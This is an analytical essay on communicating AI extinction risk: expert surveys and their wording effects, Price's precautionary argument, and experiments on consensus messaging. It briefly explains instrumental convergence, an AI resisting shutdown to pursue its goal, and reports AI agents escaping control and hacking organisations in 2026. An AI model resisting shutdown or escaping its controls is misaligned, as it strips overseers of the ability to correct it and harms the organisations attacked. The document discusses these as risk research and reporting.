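In the first experiment, people who had read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms such as bias and job loss. If the headlines had distracted them from those harms, the ratings should have fallen.

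In the second experiment, perceived impact fell and perceived likelihood rose, though neither change was significant after correction. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may see losing a job as less grave and AI in general as more powerful. But the third experiment's published figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely, at least among Americans.

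In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But people can rate two dangers as likely at once, whereas newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited budgets. Loi and colleagues point to the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An experiment with headlines can't show whether some of that money would otherwise have gone to work on immediate harms.

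In August 2023, AI researchers Brauner and Chan replied to the distraction charge in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that people don't have to choose, because fixing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction threats. Loi and colleagues agree that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but they think cooperation breaks down when one side's method of calculation always puts extinction first.

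### How small a risk deserves attention

The philosopher Huw Price wrote a direct reply to Nature's editors. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that they had ignored a basic rule of safety, which is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In its simplest form, suppose a disaster with probability $p$ would cause a loss $L$, and a precaution that costs $C$ would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking when

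$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, and the precaution against it costs as much as it would be worth spending to save 8,000 lives. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above one in a million. This calculation leaves out future generations, so someone can reject longtermism and still think extinction deserves attention.

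Price suggests only a very crude upper bound for AI, the risk in commercial aviation, which is about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The median researcher in the survey Hoes and Gilardi cite gave 5 percent, which is 500,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, since there are about 100,000 flights a day and humanity can go extinct only once.

Price's other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers gave the physicist Richard Feynman an estimate of about one in 100. They had few past launches to learn from, so they also had to use judgment. Price thinks this answers people who dismiss estimates of AI risk as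 subjective, because decision-makers have to use the best estimates they can get.

The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a risk. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than treating a false alarm. Price says that anyone who dismisses the risk of extinction likewise needs a very strong case, and that Nature's editors didn't have the expertise to make one. He called their dismissal "little short of reckless", though he took no side on whether the danger was real.

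The rule seems to let people demand anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Loi and colleagues would say that those are only personal judgments. But a critic who rejects the estimates because nobody can know the probability can't then claim to know that it is tiny.

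The rule is less helpful when precautions have large downsides. Ng believes that fear of nuclear energy led to millions of deaths, and Sacks believes that slowing AI development would hand a powerful technology to China. If either kind of loss is likely with AI, then $C$ is very large too. Price has a good argument for research, monitoring and public discussion, which have fairly small downsides, but he would need a much stronger one to justify a ban on superintelligence.

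### Objections to the method

Even someone who accepts all of Price's argument could dislike consensus messages, because they tell people what experts believe but not why. People who hear that most researchers want a slowdown don't learn whether the worry is cyberattacks or extinction, so they can't easily judge whether a proposed law would help or what kind of news should change their minds.

Price recommends listening to experts on new risks, "insofar as you can tell who they are". Critics of the warnings also rely on authority. Axios introduced LeCun's views by mentioning his Turing Award and his 40 years of experience, and few readers could check his claims about machine reasoning. Since most people have to trust somebody, it is fairer to ask campaigners to give the experts' reasons along with the number and to say when experts disagree.

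A count of experts can also mislead if some of them hide their doubts. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes policy discussions in which people apologised for sounding sceptical before raising a concern, and insisted that they weren't sceptics. This is one person's experience, but it is a good reason to prefer anonymous surveys to signed statements. Experts may soon feel pressure to hide their fears too. According to Basu, some people inside AI companies worry that warnings about catastrophe will come to look like opposition to Trump, who has called such fears a "hoax".

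Other critics object to the word "denialist". Louis Rosenberg, an AI executive, had used "AI denialism" for the belief that AI progress is stalling. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens replied that the label should be kept for people who reject established facts. Applying it to ordinary critics turns readers against them before they have heard the argument, which logicians call poisoning the well. Stevens is right about this. He is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design over evolution, but dismissing him for that reason would also be poisoning the well.

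People who reject the warnings use loaded labels too. Andreessen calls concern about AI risk an apocalypse cult, and Ng's title calls his opponents' arguments propaganda.

The most worrying objection is that forewarning works as well for a false claim as for a true one. Ng's letter, for example, resembles an inoculation. He tells readers to prepare for a flood of messages about AI in warfare and the environment, says that many of the people spreading them have selfish motives, and assures readers that data centres are better for the environment than the public thinks. Basu reports that after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his fellow hosts of the "All-In" podcast told listeners that the reaction was an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Someone who believed them would have had a reason to distrust the next warning before hearing it.

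Defenders of inoculation can reply that people also use statistics and photographs to mislead, and nobody wants to give those up. They can warn only about claims that the record contradicts and show people where to check. It is still unclear whether forewarning improves *discernment*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, or just makes people suspicious of everything.

### Which objections depend on facts

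That question is factual, and experiments can help answer it. Surveys can show how far experts agree and whether fear of AI is making teenagers depressed. Whether warnings lead to regulation or prevent it is also a factual question, but it is harder to settle because nobody can see which laws would have passed without the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi have answered part of the charge that warnings are a distraction, and figures on research funding and news coverage could answer more of it.

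Evidence can't settle how to weigh a small chance of everyone dying against harms that some people already suffer. Loi and colleagues would protect basic rights even where a calculation of expected losses favours something else. Price's burden of proof depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do, but also on how much risk people should have to accept for benefits they may never receive. The objection to using authority in place of reasons is also mostly about values, because someone who thinks people deserve to hear the reasons will still object to giving them only a count of experts, even if the count is accurate and changes minds.

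## How far AI experts agree about the risks

People who sign a public statement about AI are self-selected, and Kestin and Soares (2026) show how much difference that can make in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who completed questionnaires both before and after the talk, 93 percent agreed beforehand with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70 percent of US voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The talk probably attracted people who already shared Soares's fears, just as a public statement attracts signatures from people who already agree with it.

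Surveys of experts have a milder form of this problem, since experts can choose not to respond. Researchers also differ in whom they invite and what they ask, so both sides of the dispute can find a figure that supports their view.

### How one survey produces several true headlines

The much-quoted 5 percent chance of extinction comes from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 15 percent) took part. They asked roughly half of the participants how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

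The mean is higher than the median because some people gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80 percent, their median would be 5 percent and their mean 16.1 percent. Without the 80 percent answer, the median would still be 5 percent, but the mean would drop to 9 percent.

Someone could write any of these headlines about the 2023 survey without saying anything false:

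| Headline | Result behind it |
|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher sees a 5 percent chance of extinction or something as bad | The median |
| AI researchers put that chance at about one in six on average | The mean, 16.2 percent |
| Nearly four in ten see at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome | 38 percent, on the assumption that machines will one day do every task better than people |
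| Most AI researchers think good outcomes are more likely than bad | 68 percent, on the same assumption |
| Seven in ten want society to give AI safety research more priority | 70 percent |

A reader of the first headline may group extinction with other remote dangers. The second gives the odds of Russian roulette, one in six. The third sounds alarming too, though it means that 62 percent put the chance below 10 percent. The fourth is reassuring, and the fifth gives people something to support but no sense of how afraid to be. A campaigner who quoted only the second, or a lobbyist who quoted only the fourth, would mislead people even though the quote was accurate.

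Some writers go further than any of these. TIME's profile of the survey's lead researcher, *Katja Grace*, says AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but 30 percent of those surveyed didn't ask for it to have more priority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe, but cites the 38 percent from the third headline, which is a minority. In the same survey, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, which would have been better support for the claim, though a majority of that size is hardly a broad consensus.

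The answers also depend on wording, sometimes in ways that make no sense. Grace and colleagues asked a different group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the median in this group was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question. Forecasts of AI progress had the same problem. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Such answers are rough guesses, and a consensus message shouldn't present them as measurements.

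Some researchers objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He thought they came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics also declined, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

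AI Impacts ran the survey, and its *FAQ* defending it gives good reasons to doubt that self-selection much affected the results. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95 percent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. People who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This last result is the most convincing, since people with so little interest in the subject were unlikely to take part because of it, though it doesn't make them good forecasters.

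### What later surveys found

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided asking for probabilities because they thought such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In summer 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers online, and they analysed 4,260 replies. About 3 percent of the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

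Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But respondents could name only one main worry, so naming something else doesn't show that they were unconcerned about extinction, just as the 89 percent who didn't name malicious use may still be concerned about it. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can worry more about fraud because it is already happening. The team also had a separate category for alignment and control, which received 4 percent of the answers, and some of those respondents may have had extinction in mind.

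Another question asked by O'Donovan and colleagues gives better evidence that most AI researchers are optimistic. Only 9 percent of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an official survey. O'Donovan and colleagues had a larger sample than Grace and colleagues, but only about 4 percent of the people they invited responded. A large sample reduces chance errors but can't correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't.

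Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, also found experts less worried than the public. They wrote 71 short descriptions of what AI might do or become, from creating many jobs to seeing humans as a threat. Then 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On the whole, the experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value. The two groups had similar views of AI in medical diagnosis and of its use by criminals, but differed more on letting AI decide legal cases or make political decisions.

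Experts see less risk from AI in general than other people do, so accurately reporting their views may not make the public more worried. But the 71 scenarios cover everything from art to warfare, so we can infer little about extinction from the overall result.

Specialists in AI risk are much gloomier. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 of them, from 37 countries, in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 20 percent completed the survey. Other participants had nominated themselves.

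For each risk in their own area, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards. The highest average estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, that estimate was 12 percent.

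The University of Queensland (2026) announced these averages as what "experts believe". But the specialists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so few of them may hold a view close to the average. A $100 billion loss with no deaths would also count as catastrophic, though it is far less severe than extinction.

The most recent detailed forecasts come from a standing panel of experts, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The paper's co-authors do not all expect disaster. They include Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology". In May and June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030,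 and 10 percent if AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work by then (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about speed. Suppose that two experts accept both of those figures and, for simplicity, that no other scenario is possible. The first gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and the second gives it 90 percent. Their overall estimates are

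$$0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 2.8\%$$

$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 9.2\%.$$

One is more than three times the other, though the two experts agree completely about how dangerous each kind of AI would be.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, and members of the public gave it 35 percent. So experts can be more worried than the public about one outcome and less worried about another. In the study by Brauner and colleagues, experts also thought AI developments were more likely than the public did, but expected less harm from them overall.

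### Who counts as an expert

The results of these surveys differ partly because their organisers counted different people as experts. Grace and colleagues invited anyone who had published in one of six venues. O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it as a tool. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required participants to have either at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Many researchers in the two broader surveys may resemble Baum's television weather forecasters, while many of the risk specialists may have chosen their work because they were already worried.

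Severin Field surveyed both AI builders and safety specialists for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. About one in ten worked on AI safety. To find out how much they knew about the subject, Field asked about terms such as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, an AI would have a reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goal was, because it could achieve very little once it was off.

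Twenty-one percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. Field's summary wrongly says that only 21 percent had heard of it.

The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a *controllable tool*. They tended to think that future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the second saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent*. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

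Safety researchers mostly belonged to the second cluster. When Field asked whether catastrophic risks were overstated, their average answer was 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. There were only about ten safety researchers, so their exact average means little, but the gap is wide. Inviting more of one group could change a survey's result a great deal.

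Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, but the evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which explains only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and opinions barely changed. Reading for a few minutes teaches people much less than studying a subject, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Still, the experiment gives no sign that experts would quickly agree if shown the arguments.

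No definition of an expert is neutral, so the best a writer can do is name the group, such as "researchers who publish at leading AI conferences" or "specialists in AI risk", instead of writing "the experts".

### Attention and probability

Experts come closest to agreeing that the risks deserve attention. In Field's survey, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 in one of his tables), but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views can be consistent, since someone might think that a 20 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe is far too high and that a 1 percent chance would still justify a lot of work. Huw Price's rule that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability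 also supports working on a small risk of catastrophe.

In 2023, 70 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed wanted safety research to have more priority, but they didn't all have extinction in mind. The survey defined such research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret and studying which policies would spread AI's benefits, and one version of the question also mentioned reducing bias. Asked about the problem of AI systems that do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54 percent called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field. But respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

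Experts also agree to some extent about who is responsible. Two thirds of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought that the creators of AI systems should answer for their real-world effects. For most of the 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the specialists put the main responsibility on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. But researchers disagree about how fast AI should advance. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 percent said faster progress and 27 percent said the current speed.

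The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led and the British government published in 2025 and again in 2026, is the nearest thing AI has to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It covers threats ranging from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes. The 2025 edition treated loss of control as a risk worth examining but said experts disagreed greatly about its likelihood, with some considering it implausible and others likely. It gave no agreed probability of extinction and recommended no particular policy. A campaigner can cite the report to show that a large international group takes loss of control seriously, but not that the group expects it to happen.

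A truthful consensus message could therefore read: "In a 2023 survey, 70 percent of AI researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority, but they disagreed widely about the chance of catastrophe." The second half weakens the message, but without it many people would probably assume that the researchers also agreed about the danger. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, states more briefly that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

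### What would show that a consensus exists

To show a stronger consensus, researchers would need to test one precise claim, such as "AI companies do not yet know how to control systems smarter than people". They would have to decide beforehand whom to count as an expert and how much agreement to require. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recognizes consensus on its five-point ratings of vulnerability and responsibility only if at least 90 percent of the answers are within one point of the median and more than 60 percent are exactly on it.

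The organisers didn't apply this rule to probabilities, where agreement would mean that most answers were close together. In 2023 the answers were far apart. The median answer to the main extinction question was only 5 percent, but the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

More people would also have to respond. If 70 percent of respondents agree with a claim but only 15 percent of the people invited respond, then the organisers have heard agreement from

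$$0.15 \times 0.70 = 10.5\%$$

of the people they invited. The true level of agreement could be as low as 10.5 percent, if everyone who ignored the invitation disagrees, or as high as 95.5 percent, if they all agree. Neither extreme is plausible, and checks like those AI Impacts made can narrow the range. But if 75 percent responded, the range would be 52.5 to 77.5 percent, and the organisers could be sure of a majority among the people they invited without any assumptions about the rest.

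The claim should also have majority support among academics, company researchers and safety specialists separately, so that a large group's answers don't hide disagreement in a small one. That support should hold when the question is worded differently. The 2023 extinction estimates changed with the wording.

Even a very good survey could soon be out of date, and researchers carried out nearly all of these before AI agents escaped control and hacked other organisations in summer 2026. In 2023, 35 percent of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said slower progress would make them most optimistic. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. This difference may not mean that researchers have changed their minds, because Grace and colleagues did not ask what they wanted developers to do. To find out, someone would have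 to put the 2023 question to a similar sample again.

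## Do messages about expert agreement change beliefs?

Even a perfect survey of AI experts might not change public opinion, because people might not hear the result or be persuaded by it. Most research on whether people are persuaded by messages about expert agreement is about climate change. Much of it tests the *gateway belief model*, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015.

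### How the gateway belief model works

Suppose a woman guesses that 70 percent of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, then hears that 97 percent do. She raises her *perceived consensus*, her estimate of how many experts agree. This makes her surer that the warming is real and human-made, and more worried about it. Her stronger belief and worry then make her readier to support action such as a carbon tax. Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the message is supposed to change her other opinions by first changing this estimate.

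The method draws partly on campaigns against student drinking. Students often misjudge how much drinking is normal on their campus, so psychologists asked them to guess and then told them the true figure, which was typically much lower. Such campaigns changed some students' own attitudes. Van der Linden and colleagues applied the same approach to people's estimates of how many scientists agree.

If the model is right, people who want less action can reduce support for it by lowering perceived consensus. Dolan (2025), in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, describes a study in which misinformation about climate change lowered perceived consensus. People who perceived less consensus tended to believe less strongly in human-caused warming and to support action less.

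Researchers usually test the middle of the chain by multiplying two numbers. Let $a$ be the number of points by which the message raises perceived consensus, and let $b$ be the number of points of belief that go with each point of perceived consensus. With invented figures of 15 and 0.2, the *indirect effect* of the message on belief is

$$a \times b = 15 \times 0.2 = 3 \text{ points.}$$

If each point of belief goes with 0.3 points of support for a policy, the effect on support is $15 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ points. So under this model, a message can change people's estimates a lot but their support for the policy very little.

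### Why the indirect effect may not be causal

Researchers can be fairly sure about $a$ because they randomly assign who sees the message. But $b$ is only a correlation, because they don't randomly assign people's estimates of expert agreement.

A made-up population shows how trust in scientists can create a false indirect effect. Half the people trust scientists, guess that 80 percent of experts agree, and score 60 on a scale of belief. The other half distrust scientists, guess 50 percent, and score 54. A 30-point difference in perceived consensus therefore goes with a six-point difference in belief, so $b$ is $6/30 = 0.2$. Suppose that trust explains the whole difference in belief and perceived consensus has no effect. A message that raises everyone's estimate by 15 points would then change nobody's belief, but a researcher would still calculate an indirect effect of $15 \times 0.2 = 3$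 points.

The researcher's model would make the sums come out by adding a *direct effect*, which covers every other way the message might work:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + a \times b = -3 + 3 = 0.$$

The numbers fit two explanations. The message may persuade people through perceived consensus but annoy them in some other way, so that the two effects cancel out. Or $b$ may not be causal.

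The product measures a causal effect only if nothing outside the model, such as trust, influences both perceived consensus and belief. Belief also must not influence perceived consensus, as it would if worried people assume that scientists are worried too. Finally, the message must not change some third thing that then affects both. One plausible candidate is people's opinion of the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), which used a nationally representative experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people who hear about a consensus also learn something about the scientists. If agreement makes scientists look more competent, people might change their beliefs for that reason, and the product would wrongly count that change as an effect of perceived consensus.

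The total effect needs none of these assumptions, because it comes from a simple comparison with the control group.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the theory fails on this comparison. In 2017 he reanalysed the first gateway experiment, which had about 1,100 participants. He reported that people who saw the consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or support for action. In his view, the published statistical model obscured this result.

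Van der Linden and colleagues replied that their theory is about indirect effects, which can exist even when the total effect is too small to detect. They are right, and an experiment with a few hundred people is too small to detect a change of 0.9 points. But the same pattern could appear if perceived consensus had no effect, so their reply shows only that the results don't rule out the theory. Their better answer was a larger experiment, reported in 2019, with more than 6,000 Americans. This time the message had small effects on beliefs and support.

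Kahan and van der Linden's group also disagree about how much political or cultural identity makes people resist consensus messages. Kahan's theory of *cultural cognition* holds that people accept or dismiss evidence according to whether it suits their political or cultural group, so a consensus message should push the two sides further apart. Van der Linden and colleagues expect less resistance, because conservatives can accept that scientists agree without giving up their own views. Kahan also objects that laboratory experiments leave out the competing messages and partisan listeners of a real debate.

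### What the climate experiments found

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) is the widest test of the total effect. The researchers randomly divided 10,527 people into three groups. One group read the classic message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another read that message and also that 88 percent of surveyed IPCC authors think climate change is a crisis. The control group read neither.

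The table compares people who read the classic message with the control group. The last column shows the percentage of the control group that the average message reader ranks above, so 50 percent means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | 95 percent interval | Average reader ranks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68 percent |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54 percent |
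| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52 percent |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52 percent |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51 percent |

The effects get smaller along the chain, as the model predicts, and the effect on support is almost zero. If support were a yes-or-no question with half the public in favour, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would be one percentage point, and the top of the interval would be only four. The researchers found weak evidence that the message had no effect on support. Their data were about 1.6 times as likely if the effect was zero as if it was positive.

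If the messages affected belief and support entirely by changing perceived consensus, raising perceived consensus by one standard deviation would raise belief in human causation by $0.10/0.47 \approx 0.2$ standard deviations and support by only $0.02/0.47 \approx 0.04$. The researchers didn't test this chain of effects, because they hadn't measured all of the participants' beliefs beforehand.

The experiment may understate how much effect the message could have. The participants, recruited through social media, were young (34 on average) and mostly had university degrees. Before reading the message, they guessed on average that 85 percent of climate scientists agreed, which left only 12 points to correct. The American participants guessed 88.5 percent, far above the 67 percent that Americans in general had guessed some years earlier. The message had a larger effect on people who had started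 with low estimates or hadn't heard it before.

The consensus message also had a slightly larger effect on people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists, which counts against the prediction that consensus messages divide people. But the effect was larger mainly because those groups started with lower estimates. A left-leaning person who started at 75 percent would probably move further than a right-leaning person who started at the same point. So politics may make people somewhat less ready to accept the figure, but it didn't make them reject it.

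Part of the large effect on perceived consensus may come from people repeating a number they have just read, such as "97 percent", without believing it. Other experiments have found an effect days or weeks later, so people do remember the figure, but they could still doubt it.

*Meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many experiments, have found similar results. The two cited in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that consensus messages raised perceived consensus by about 0.56 standard deviations and personal attitudes such as belief and worry by 0.09 to 0.12. One found no effect on policy support, but it pooled consensus messages with other kinds of climate message, so it doesn't isolate their effect. A few American experiments have found effects on support. Still, a single consensus message is likely to change support very little, if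 at all.

A message with a small effect can be worth sending if it costs almost nothing to send. But people who have already heard it have less to learn from it, so sending it ten times won't have ten times the effect.

### Vaccines and nuclear power

In early 2021 a team of economists surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90 percent trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. In a representative sample of 2,101 members of the public, nine in ten underestimated the doctors' trust, and the most common guess was 50 percent. The economists told a random part of the sample the true figure, then repeatedly asked everyone in the sample over the next nine months whether they had been vaccinated.

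People who heard the figure formed more accurate beliefs about doctors. Their vaccination rate was also about four percentage points higher, and the difference lasted through the nine months. The experiment measured what people did for themselves, not whether they supported a policy such as compulsory vaccination. But it is a good answer to the complaint about laboratories, because one piece of information made a difference even while the country was arguing about vaccines.

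The message about Czech doctors probably worked better than the climate messages partly because it corrected a larger mistake. Typical Czechs were 40 points off, compared with 12 points for participants in the climate experiment. The doctors' opinion probably also settled most of the question people were asking themselves, which was whether to get a free vaccine they could have within the week. Someone who learns that people cause global warming still has to decide whether a carbon tax is a good idea.

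For AI, this suggests that telling people what experts want done might affect policy support more than telling them how worried experts are. The share of researchers who favour slowing frontier AI development is more relevant to a voter's decision about policy than researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction. No experiment has compared the two messages.

A 2026 experiment on nuclear power suggests that the Czech result may not hold everywhere. It had about 1,630 American participants, roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Each person guessed what percentage of a group supported expanding nuclear energy, read the real percentage and then guessed again. Some participants guessed about scientists, 65 percent of whom supported expansion, and others about their own party or the opposing party.

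People who read about scientists raised their estimates by about nine points more than people who read about parties. The difference was smaller among conservatives, contrary to the result in the 27 countries. The researchers asked how safe, clean, cheap and reliable people thought nuclear energy was, but didn't measure policy support. People who raised their estimates more tended to think worse of nuclear energy, so the indirect effect on these opinions had the wrong sign. They also reported less trust in science.

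The researchers suggest that people may feel bad when they discover how wrong they were. That is possible, but the result could also come from how the researchers measured the change. Somebody who goes from 30 to 65 percent changes much more than somebody who goes from 60 to 65, and may well have disliked nuclear power from the start. Large changes would then identify people who were already sceptical, even if the message made no one more hostile. This is the same problem with $b$ as before, with the sign reversed. Every participant also read some kind of message, so there was no untreated group for measuring the total effect.

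The messages about people's own party lowered their estimates. The researchers compare this to a backfire effect, in which a correction moves people the wrong way. But only 39 percent of Democrats favoured nuclear energy in a Gallup poll they cite, so a Democrat who had guessed 55 percent ought to lower her estimate after reading the real figure. Messages about AI could easily have the same effect, because the true figures are often lower than a campaigner would like.

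### The experiments on AI

The closest test of the gateway belief model on AI is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in *Science Communication* on 24 February 2026. It reports two preregistered experiments in which the messages promoted AI that benefits society, rather than warning about AI.

The messages raised perceived consensus. Higher perceived consensus was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. The effects on support were indirect, calculated by multiplying the messages' effect on perceived consensus by the later associations. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation only of the messages' effect on perceived consensus. The later associations may exist because people who already liked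 AI were more inclined to think that scientists liked it too.

The route also depended on how well people thought scientists could work together, which *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* calls "collective scientific efficacy". The path through beliefs was stronger among people who rated scientists low on this, while the path through hope was stronger among those who rated them high. That makes some sense, since people who hope for good things from AI research presumably expect researchers to be able to deliver them.

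These experiments are decent evidence that a message can change people's estimates of expert agreement about AI, and a warning could probably change them too. They are much weaker evidence about how people would respond once their estimates changed. Hope was half of the mechanism in these experiments, and a warning about extinction is unlikely to produce much hope. It is also easy for people to support research, whereas slowing AI development would mean giving up some of its benefits.

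A warning might need to persuade people that something can be done. An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared emotional appeals about existential risk from AI. Fear was a major driver of support for pausing development, but support for regulation seemed to depend even more on convincing people that the regulation would work than on fear. If so, a message that only reports how many experts are worried leaves out what would most increase support for regulation.

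Short warnings that don't mention experts have had small effects. In one American experiment, some participants read a sentence reporting that "some say" AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Fifty-five percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of participants who read no such sentence. A consensus message might have a larger effect because it cites many experts instead of unnamed people.

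No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people how many experts regard AI as a serious risk changes their beliefs or their support for policies. People who say that such messages work, or that they backfire, are extrapolating from research on climate change, vaccines or the promotion of AI.

#### An informal poll

The nearest thing to a direct test is a poll that Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts published in September 2024. They surveyed about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. One argument appealed to expert opinion.

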